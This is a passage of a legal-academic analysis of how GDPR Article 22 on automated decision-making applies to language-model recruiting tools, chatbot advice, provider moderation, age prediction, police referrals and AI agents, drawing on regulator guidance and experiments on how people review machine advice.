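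A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's information duties, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, when Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority found that Uber had not provided adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

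### How far a reviewer may rely on the advice

The regulators' criteria are about how the reviewer works, whereas the SCHUFA test is about how strongly the decision-maker draws on the score, so they can give different results. A recruiter who reads every application carefully and agrees with a good model nearly every time satisfies the regulators' criteria, but her employer may still have to explain why the model's output did not play the "determining role".

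Davis and Schwemer saw the difficulty some months before the judgment and argued that "decision" should include recommendations. Nothing in Article 22 limits the word to the last step, and they thought it absurd for a company to escape the rule by involving a person who changes nothing. They also raised the obvious objection that a machine's recommendation, taken by itself, is always solely automated. If every recommendation that leads to a result is a decision, "solely" no longer excludes anything, and courts try to give each word of a law some meaning.

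One way out is to let the degree of reliance do the excluding, so that advice becomes a decision only once the human follows it closely enough. Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof reads SCHUFA roughly like this, and the EDPS comes close to it for generative AI. EDPS tells EU institutions that using a generative system does not necessarily mean automated decision-making. They should attend to the weight its information has in the final steps, and to whether it has "a decisive influence" on the decision. (This concerns Article 24 of the institutions' own data protection regulation, which mirrors Article 22.)

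The EDPS illustrates this with a generative system that scores job applications and suggests whom to interview. The fictional institution decides against using it for now because of possible bias and insufficient precision. If it did use the system, it would have to rely on one of the exceptions and provide safeguards. The example does not describe what the selection staff would do with the suggestions, so the EDPS seems to assume that scores and suggestions at this stage will be decisive. This is guidance and decides no actual case, but it is about as near as a supervisory authority has come to applying the rule to case B for a language model.

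However, measuring reliance by agreement has the odd consequence that a permitted process may become prohibited because the model improved. For example, if an employer replaces a mediocre model with a much better one, a recruiter who reads just as carefully as before may go from agreeing with it 80% of the time to 98%.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, avoids this in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the state secretary responsible for taxes. It accepts that "decision" excludes very little, since the term covers any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Meaningful human involvement then comes after the decision, when a reviewer must be able to stop or change it before it affects the person. To do that, the reviewer has to know how the automated process works and how it shapes the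 outcome.

The authority applied this to tax returns that software selects for a manual check. The assessment that follows the check is in principle outside Article 22, because an official has intervened. Selection itself can still have significant effects, which need separate examination. On this view, the score in SCHUFA fell under the rule because it led to the refusal without the involvement of anyone who could and would prevent it.

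The Munich court's test is easier for controllers to meet, because it may be enough that a person still has a choice. The manager in the ICO's example, who could have opened the red applications but did not, would arguably pass it.

The three approaches give different answers for a recruiter who has noticed that the model predicts job performance better than she does. She reads each application, forms a view, and follows the model whenever its prediction differs from her view. Under the reliance reading, the model makes the decision. The Dutch approach probably gives the same result, since the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to overrule the algorithm where necessary and she has resolved never to do so. Under the Munich approach, she might count as having a choice.

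A recruiter may usually defer to the model but depart from it when an application contains something it handled badly, such as a foreign qualification. Under the Dutch approach, her decisions fall outside Article 22. Under the reliance reading, they may still fall within it if she rarely departs from the model. The Dutch result seems better, because it keeps a meaning for "solely" and does not penalise an employer for buying a good model. But the CJEU's wording concerns how strongly the human draws on the output, so an employer that relies on the Dutch view is taking a risk until the court says more. The reliance reading is also more practical for applicants, who may be able to show that a recruiter usually agreed with the model but can hardly show what she was thinking.

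### A recruiter who accepts 95% of the recommendations

Suppose that in case B the model recommends "invite" or "reject" for each of the 400 applications, and the recruiter follows it in 380 cases, or 95%. (These numbers are invented.) The recruiter may be approving recommendations without reviewing them, but a careful recruiter with a good model could produce the same figure.

Call a recommendation wrong if the recruiter would have decided differently after studying the application properly. If she overrules only wrong recommendations, then

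override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that she catches.

The employer knows the override rate, 5%, and neither of the other two numbers. Very different situations fit:

| Wrong recommendations among the 400 | Share she catches | Overrides | Wrong recommendations that go through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 25% | 20 | 60 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |

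She might also have overruled 20 recommendations at random to appear to be working. The decisions are solely automated if she confirms the recommendations without considering the cases, even when every recommendation is correct.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. A high rate is not reassuring. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. If an employer set its recruiters a target for overrides, they would presumably meet it by overriding the system in borderline cases.

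The easiest improvement is to split the agreement rate by type of recommendation. If the model recommended 320 rejections and 80 invitations, and all 20 overrides were among the invitations, the recruiter agreed with 100% of the recommendations to reject, and the rejected applicants are the ones with a complaint. The ICO worried about this pattern with the red candidates.

Logs can show how long a reviewer spent on each application. If she spent four minutes on each one with a recommendation to invite and six seconds on each of the others, she cannot have read the others. Longer times prove less, because a file can be open without being read. The EDPS checklist includes measuring reaction times and setting a maximum workload per shift, which at least shows whether careful reading was possible.

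The employer learns more if the recruiter decides 50 applications before she sees any recommendation. If she agrees with the model on 48 of them, her 95% agreement rate with the recommendations in view is unremarkable. If she agrees on 40, she would have departed from the model in about 80 of the 400 cases without the recommendations, but she departed in only 20 with them. So the recommendations changed her decision on about 60 people. Some of those changes may be improvements, for example where the model flagged a missing licence she had overlooked, so somebody should ask her about a few of them. The employer can also have two recruiters decide the same applications independently, without recommendations. If they agree with each other 85% of the time, but each agrees with the model 95% of the time when they see its recommendations, the recommendations are probably influencing both.

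The employer can measure the share of errors she catches by slipping 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into her queue. If she catches five, her rate is around 25%, and the second row of the table probably applies. Twenty is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, but even at 49% about half the errors go through. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the EDPS both recommend tests of this kind, the EDPS on condition that they do not affect the people concerned. The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes, which is easy to arrange with a language model, since the employer can instruct it to argue for rejecting a strong applicant and the result will be as fluent as its usual output.

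Human involvement can be tested without knowing the right decision. Two recruiters receive the same application, one with a recommendation to invite the applicant and the other with a recommendation to reject, while a third person makes the real decision. If the recruiters keep agreeing with whichever recommendation they see, the recommendation is determining their choices.

All of this evidence describes a recruiter's habits, but an applicant who wants to know whether anyone considered her letter needs a record of her own case. The ICO expects organisations to record how the human was involved. A written reason that mentions something in her application that the model's output left out would be fairly good evidence that someone considered it. However, a recruiter can ask the same chatbot to write that reason, so a log showing that the recruiter opened the letter before clicking "reject"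 is also useful.

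## What experiments show about people who review model advice

Researchers have used planted errors and opposite recommendations to test how online volunteers, recruiters, doctors and benefits staff review a machine's advice. An employer could run similar tests on its own recruiter. The results bear on an assumption behind Article 22, that a person who reviews such advice protects the people it concerns.

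In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies expect, because they are bad at telling which outputs are wrong. His evidence included records of how judges, police officers and child welfare staff overrode their systems. Second, requiring a human reviewer therefore makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its errors. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before they adopt it.

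He wrote before offices had chatbots, so the later experiments test whether his argument carries over to language models.

### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States screen invented résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. One candidate was plainly unqualified. Of the other four, two were white and two were from one other racial group, and a separate panel had rated their work histories about equal. The researchers signalled race through names and club memberships. Participants did one round unaided, then three with recommendations that were presented as an AI's but scripted by the researchers. One set of recommendations was balanced, another favoured one race about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white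 candidates in a ranking test, and the third recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Choosing three of the four plausible candidates always produces a majority of one race. For well-paid jobs, unaided participants chose a white majority about 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the recommendations went only to white candidates and fell to 9% when they went only to non-white candidates. With the milder bias, the figures were 75% and 25%, almost exactly the rates at which the recommendations favoured white candidates. Distrusting the recommendations gave little protection, since participants who called them poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority for these jobs when only non-white candidates were recommended.

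Because the candidates were equally good and only the advice changed, the advice must have caused the shift. An agreement rate alone could not show this. The experiment is weaker evidence of blind deference, since people who see no difference between four candidates may reasonably let a recommendation break the tie. A recruiter whose applicants differ more would have more reason to depart from the advice. The participants were also not professional recruiters and were not accountable to anyone, although the researchers chose the time limit, about a minute per qualified résumé, to match real screening.

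Many participants may have done roughly what regulators ask, which is awkward for the law. Reading every résumé before choosing is more than a token gesture, yet over hundreds of rounds the participants' choices reproduced the bias. A rejected candidate would have had no way to notice, because each choice looked reasonable on its own.

Professionals resisted the advice more, but the outcome was no safer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. One group had no advice. A second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from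 a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, not language models. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Adherence was low in both advised groups. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more than the discriminatory generic model. Most would have earned more by following the advice, since their pay depended on how well the applicants they chose performed. Still, the advice changed which applicants they chose. Unaided participants favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into a preference for men and also disadvantaged Italians.

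An employer could present a 55% agreement rate as proof that its recruiters think for themselves, and that might satisfy the Munich court's test of whether the person still has a choice. In this experiment, however, that rate accompanied discrimination that the model had introduced. Participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant and could not look up anything else, so the experiment does not show whether a reviewer with the whole file would have done better.

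### Doctors and wrong answers

Hiring experiments with equally good candidates have no right answer, so they cannot measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches. Medical ones can.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with the error-free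 suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The trial had no group that worked without the model, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice in one group with the benefit from good advice in the other. The trial does show that a training course of the kind regulators recommend did not make reviewers reliable.

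Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had each participant answer before seeing any advice, which separates the two effects. The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, with 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, a physician saw the answer of a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts combine into this breakdown:

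| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Right final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians were clearly more accurate with the model's advice than without it, but less accurate than the model alone, which was right 87.5% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in most cases (31 of 48). But across all 92 decisions where the model was wrong, they ended up with the right answer in only a third.

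The result varied greatly with how physicians judged the citations. When a physician had been right and judged that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, that fell to 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so a physician whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Still, a recruiter whose model quotes the applicant's own letter in support of "do not invite" is in a position much closer to these physicians' than someone reviewing a credit score, which comes without citations.

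The most favourable evidence for human review comes from a trial of a specialised image model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without the model's help. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This contradicts the idea that people inevitably follow a machine that is nearly always right. However, the pathologists were judging the kind of material they judge every day, so the result is weak evidence about how well a recruiter would review a chatbot's advice.

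### Caseworkers and benefits staff

Decisions about public benefits are closer to those that Article 22 covers. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

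Caseworkers without a chatbot scored 49% for accuracy. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 27 percentage points higher, while those with the worst scored only eight points higher. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by two-thirds even though caseworkers usually got those questions right unaided.

The same people also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions scored just 65%, compared with 22% in the control group. Every departure from those suggestions was a mistake, but a supervisor looking at override rates would count it as independent judgement.

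Gosciak and colleagues had to write the chatbot's suggestions beforehand to vary them, so the caseworkers could not ask it follow-up questions or challenge its answers. The caseworkers advise clients but do not decide who is eligible. The experiment therefore shows how a suggestion changes a professional's answer to a question about rules, which is one part of a benefits decision.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, came closer to a real decision by working with the Colorado staff who decide unemployment claims, using historical cases. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, these staff must send both sides follow-up questions. The researchers trained language models to suggest topics and draft the questions, which staff could edit, and ran a randomised trial against staff who worked unaided. Staff rated the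 system highly, and its questions were better than those in the old files, but it did not improve quality or speed compared with the unaided group. It may have reduced differences between adjudicators.

This resembles case C, because the model gives no verdict but influences which facts the decision-maker learns. If adjudicators do become more alike, claimants depend less on who handles their file. But a topic that the model tends to miss may be missing from many files. The trial assessed the questions and did not establish whether the final benefits decisions were right.

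There is much less evidence from ordinary work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, which staff tended to use less over time. An experiment that puts a suggestion beside every question cannot measure that decline in use. Nobody seems to have published how often officials overrule a language model in live cases.

### Experience, order, explanations and time

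The experiments give some idea of when reviewers do better, although few of them varied these conditions directly.

Experienced reviewers are also misled by wrong advice, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. They could all see the images, so access to the underlying material, which regulators rightly insist on, is not enough to prevent these errors. The size of the drop may not carry over to practice, because the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than the pathologists'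 model.

Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the model's advice first, so their results cannot show that making reviewers decide first helped, though that order seems sensible. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial that gave physicians the model's view as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the model alone.

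Explanations often fail to help reviewers catch bad advice. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. This fits the result for citations. An explanation gives reviewers something to check, but it also gives them another reason to believe the answer.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear than regulators' concern about hurried reviews suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure did not change this 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study gives only descriptive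 figures on this point, and its experts worked under a laboratory deadline. A recruiter who spends six seconds on a rejection differs from these experts because she has not formed a judgement that the advice could overturn.

### Replies to Green

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. The pathologists rarely made mistakes because of their model's errors, and the dermatologists mostly kept their correct answers. But the later experiments support a narrower version. Reviewers miss many of a language model's errors, training did not prevent this, and biased advice can change outcomes even when reviewers often reject it.

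A defender of human review can also object that Green measures it against the wrong goal. Wilson and colleagues, whose own results are unfavorable to human review, list reasons for involving a person other than catching errors, such as accountability and reasoning that others can challenge. An applicant may reasonably want somebody to answer for her rejection even if that person makes more mistakes than the model. The French legislators of the 1970s wanted something similar. The second flaw Green identifies is a fair answer to this objection. If the recruiter could not realistically have noticed the error, holding her responsible does little for the applicant and mainly protects whoever chose the system.

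If a model outperforms the physician who reviews its advice, accuracy alone may favor removing the physician. Article 22 prohibits the equivalent in hiring unless an exception applies. Green does not want this outcome and avoids it by moving the scrutiny to when an institution decides whether to use the system at all. Walter (2023) takes a similar position in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, arguing that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

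Article 22 does not require an employer to prove in advance that its recruiter's review changes outcomes, and an employer does not break the rule merely by skipping the tests regulators recommend. But the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an authority could ask an employer that relies on the review for that proof.

Such proof would go out of date quickly with a general-purpose model. A recruiter who catches invented qualifications may miss a fluent but unfair interpretation of a career break, so the employer would have to test her again after changing the model or the instruction. An office that decides on the spot to rank candidates with its translation tool will have no evidence at all.

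## Significant effects: which outputs are serious enough

Job applicants easily meet the last condition of Article 22, that a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, as the preamble's recruiting example shows. But readers are free to ignore most of what a chatbot writes, so claims about such answers would most often fail on this condition.

### What the two phrases cover

The GDPR defines neither "legal effects" nor "similarly significantly affects". Lawyers rely mainly on the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which also contain the test for human review. The Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, first adopted the guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in 2018.

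A decision has legal effects if it affects someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, refusing child or housing benefit, and refusing someone entry to a country. This half of the test sets no minimum for how serious the effect must be. Read literally, it covers cancelling a €9 subscription, although the guidelines also state that only serious effects fall under the article.

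The GDPR covers a decision without legal effects only if it "similarly significantly" affects the person. The old Directive said only "significantly", and the Working Party infers from the added "similarly" that the impact must be comparable to that of a legal effect. The preamble's examples are an online credit refusal and automated recruiting. Nobody has a legal right to a loan or a job, but being refused one can affect a person's life as much as losing a legal right would.

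Under the guidelines, a decision is serious enough if it has the potential to do any of the following:

- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent impact
- at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against someone

The first criterion is circular, since it explains "significantly" with the same word. The examples of decisions about credit, access to health services, jobs and university admission are more useful. Binns and Veale had asked whether possible effects count or only those that occur. By using the word "potential", the guidelines indicate that possible effects count, though guidelines do not bind a court.

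### Advertisements, prices and rankings

Most targeted advertising does not meet the threshold for a significant effect. The Working Party gives the example of a fashion shop that advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. Advertising can meet the threshold if the profiling is intrusive, for instance because it follows people across websites and devices, or if the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may take one and end up deeper in debt. Personalised prices can also have a significant effect if they are so high that they effectively stop someone from buying.

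Rankings are the newest disputed area. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law on online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that showing particular content to a user may be a "decision" under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences. The EDPB's draft of the guidelines (2025) gave job and housing offers as examples. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) records concerns about applying Article 22 to rankings, advertising and the automated removal of illegal content. In response, it clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks, but it kept the possibility that some make decisions.

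A chatbot often does the same job as a ranking. If a woman asks for flats to rent, it may name three out of several hundred, and she never sees the others. If it filtered only by the budget and district she gave, her own criteria determined the selection. But if it left out the better areas because it inferred from her spelling that she was an immigrant, the result resembles the housing offers in the EDPB's draft. She would also find the omission very hard to notice, because three suitable flats look like a helpful answer.

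The test sorts the common outputs of a language model roughly as follows:

| What the model does | Effect on the person | Serious enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a job applicant a rejection (case A) | Loses the chance of a job | Yes |
| Sends a letter that ends a housing benefit | Loses a legal entitlement | Yes, a legal effect |
| Quotes each customer a different price | May pay more | Only if the price shuts the customer out |
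| Picks flats or vacancies for a particular user | Never sees the rest | Possibly |
| Refuses a request | Has to look elsewhere | Rarely |
| Answers a question about pension rules | None until the user acts on it | Usually not |

### Advice that goes badly wrong

The last row is the hardest to defend. Suppose the authorities refuse a woman a residence permit, and a chatbot tells her she has 30 days to appeal when she has 14. She misses the deadline and loses her chance to appeal. The consequence is as serious as anything on the Working Party's list. It could be just as serious for a man who asks about chest pain and is told it is probably a pulled muscle, or for someone in debt who follows a bad repayment plan.

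The argument that Article 22 covers such advice relies on the guidelines' criteria. The advice changed her behaviour, and the impact is permanent. The Working Party adds that processing with little impact on most people may significantly affect vulnerable ones. Many people who ask a chatbot about debt or deportation are vulnerable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that some users of its chatbot are struggling or in distress.

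The usual objection, that the user decided for herself what to do with the answer, is weaker than it looks. A person who signs up for a high-interest loan also decides for herself, and the Working Party still thinks the advertisement may have significantly affected her.

A more convincing test is whether the output depended on who the person was. The lender's advertisement reached its recipient because somebody had profiled her as short of money. The chatbot's user got the wrong deadline because she asked about deadlines, and it might have told anyone the same. She relied on a false statement of the law, and nobody made a decision about her. Article 22's remedies would not suit her anyway. A human reviewer could tell her the correct deadline, but only after it had passed, so she needs compensation. If every consequential answer were an automated decision, providers would also need an exception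 for each one and staff ready to reread private conversations about illness and debt.

This reply is weaker when an assistant has stored information about its user. If it uses what she said about her unpaid bills in earlier conversations to steer her towards a lender that pays for recommendations, it is doing what the advertiser did, probably more persuasively. No court or supervisory authority appears to have ruled on either situation, so this argument rests on the guidance on advertising.

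An assistant can also adapt to a user's state of mind. OpenAI describes updates that help ChatGPT detect subtle signs of risk that emerge over time. An answer that changes because the software has classified this user as at risk depends on an evaluation of her, unlike a refusal given to everyone who raises the topic. The effect is mild if she only sees the number of a crisis line, but it can be much more serious if the evaluation leads the provider to act against her account or call the police.

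### When the provider suspends an account

Providers use software to help decide who may keep using the service, which version each user gets and whose conversations go to the police. Users cannot simply ignore these outputs. OpenAI has published descriptions of all three practices.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced interventions in ChatGPT against attempts to find child sexual abuse material, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI shows a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses the user's access for a day, during which specialist support remains available. Users who keep trying may face longer pauses and eventually lose their account or be reported to the authorities.

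The pause is clearly a decision, even without relying on SCHUFA, because the system itself blocks a particular user. It is probably also solely automated, since it comes with a warning that interrupts the chat, which leaves little time for anyone to read the conversation first.

The effects of a 24-hour pause are less clear. For most people a day without a chatbot is a nuisance, and they can use another one. But a subscriber temporarily loses a service she has paid for under a contract, and the pause implies a suspicion of a grave crime that may count against her next time. The EDPB's draft mentions reputational harm from account suspensions and says it is likely that suspensions by online platforms may significantly affect people's rights. A single 24-hour pause probably falls short of the threshold, but permanent closure of an account that someone uses for work probably meets it.

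Human review before a sanction can change the outcome. OpenAI released an image classifier on the same day, and Newsroom America published figures reported by two early users. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and at invideo AI one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures concern images on other companies' services, so they do not measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's warnings, but they suggest that a flag alone is often not enough to justify a ban.

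OpenAI describes a different process for users who seem to be planning to harm others. A small trained team reviews their conversations and can ban accounts, according to the 2025 wording that Al-Sibai quotes in Futurism. If the reviewers really consider each conversation, such a ban falls outside Article 22, however serious its effects are.

The appeal a user can demand depends partly on the kind of service. The DSA requires online platforms to handle complaints about such decisions under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. But the DSA defines an online platform as a service that disseminates its users' content to the public, and a private chat does not obviously do that. A chatbot user may therefore have to rely on the provider's own procedure and the GDPR. The ICO holds for the UK that human involvement has to come before a decision takes effect. If so,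 even a good appeal does not make the original pause a human decision.

The EDPB's final text treats content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and links it to the exception for decisions authorised by law. That helps platforms justify automated moderation. It also implies that moderation can meet all three conditions, since otherwise the exception would be unnecessary.

### When the provider guesses a user's age

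OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company's software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The software may consider the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the person uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT automatically switches the account to a restricted version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult date of birth and previously used the adult version.

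The first two conditions are met because the software profiles people from their behaviour, and OpenAI describes no human review before the result changes the service. This resembles one of the Working Party's hypothetical examples, in which a company cuts a customer's credit card limit because of how other people in the area who shop at the same stores behave. Similarly, an adult may be given the teenage version because teenagers tend to chat at the same hours about the same things.

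A lower credit limit matters more than being given the teenage version of ChatGPT. That version may reduce graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and some other content, but the account stays active and the user can still study, write and ask questions. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to withhold practical information about weapons from under-18s. This may annoy an adult who writes crime novels, but it is hardly comparable to losing a loan.

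Correcting the mistake can also require an adult to hand over more personal data. Adults moved to the under-18 experience by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time through Persona, an outside company, using a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Other users have to check whether verification is available for their account, although OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* promised at launch that wrongly classified users would always have a fast and simple way back. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. Even so, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many adults minded the extra click less than having to give more personal details to correct a chatbot's mistake.

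This remedy replaces the prediction with proof of age, and nobody has to reconsider the prediction itself. Users can email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for the prediction. For most adults, the switch is probably not serious enough for Article 22 to require more. Mistaking a 14-year-old for an adult may be worse, because the child loses the protections for minors, and the Working Party holds that children need enhanced protection.

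### When the provider calls the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

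Telling the police that a named person may be about to attack someone is a decision, and its effects are serious even if the police then do nothing. The claim fails because the decision isn't fully automated. The wording that Al-Sibai quotes leaves the judgement to human reviewers. Their involvement has to be meaningful, and a court dismissed Uber's reviews of drivers as symbolic. Two hundred referrals in three months is a little over two a day, which leaves time for careful review. But the reviewers' workload depends on how many conversations they read to find those cases, and Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline.

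An automated system first picks out the conversations that the reviewers see. The Dutch authority's advice on tax returns suggests examining this selection separately. Having a stranger read a private conversation is an intrusion, but if nothing follows from the review, the user has lost no right or opportunity. The selection alone therefore probably does not meet the threshold.

Other parts of the GDPR still limit such referrals. The EDPB's draft cites a 2023 judgment about Meta in which the CJEU held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on its legitimate interests to share data with the police to prevent crime. A legal obligation can justify the sharing.

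### Agents that refuse, cancel and filter

All three conditions are easier to meet for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can act on its own output, while a chatbot's answer affects someone only when a person acts on it. A person harmed by a text has to show that the text amounted to a decision, that somebody relied on it heavily, and that the harm did not come only from the reader's own choice. If an agent cancels someone's hotel room, the cancellation is the decision, no one had to rely on the agent's output, and the booking system records the loss.

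Suppose the hotel's agent cancels a €40 booking because the guest mentioned a birthday and it predicts a noisy party. Cancelling a contract is the first legal effect on the Working Party's list, so the low price may not matter. The cancellation may count as an automated decision even if the agent doesn't evaluate the guest. The guidelines treat speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions that do not necessarily involve profiling. On that reading, an agent that cancels forty bookings after a burst pipe makes forty automated decisions. That seems excessive, and a court might rely on the guidelines' remark about serious effects to avoid that result.

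A refused refund is harder to fit under the article. If an airline's agent refuses to refund €900, the passenger keeps any right she had to the money and can still sue. Strictly speaking, the refusal has no legal effect, so the article covers it only if its effect is "similarly" significant, which depends on what €900 means to her. The article would then protect the €40 booking more readily than the €900 refund. A court could avoid this result by treating the refusal as a decision about her rights under the contract, which the Working Party's broad wording allows.

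Filtering job applicants is the clearest case of a significant effect. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) considers that shortlisting and ranking candidates with a recommender model has such an effect, because a candidate could miss an interview and potentially a job. The same reasoning applies to an agent that filters out everyone without a local postcode. Applicants do not have to prove that they would have been hired, since the Working Party also counts decisions that put someone at a serious disadvantage.

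A company that uses an agent can still argue in two ways that a person made the decision. It can point to a fixed rule. If a manager limits refunds to 30 days and the agent only checks the date, the ICO's exception for simple filters could apply. This argument is weaker for an instruction such as "refuse customers who seem to be abusing the policy", because the agent then has to judge each customer. The company can also have a member of staff approve each action first, but this helps only if she considers each customer's case.

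## Who must answer: provider, deployer or private user

Article 22 gives people rights against the controller, so a rejected applicant has to know who that is. In case A, three companies may have contributed to her rejection. One trained the model, another built a screening product on it, and the employer bought the product and switched it on. Each can plausibly claim that one of the others is the controller.

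### Roles along the chain

The EDPS warns EU institutions that the industry's terms "provider", "developer" and "deployer" do not match the GDPR's roles. A company can also be a controller for one operation and a processor for another.

EDPS gives an example with two fictional institutions. Institution D builds a tool that helps personnel departments draft job descriptions, screen CVs and summarise interview notes. D uses an outside developer's language model and collects its own training data. D is the controller for that development. The model's developer has no role in D's development work because it does not decide what D does, but it would be a processor if it had developed the model at D's request. Institution X then buys the tool, enters its applicants' data and writes the prompts, which makes X the controller for the screening. D cannot see X's system or data, so D is responsible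 only for developing the tool.

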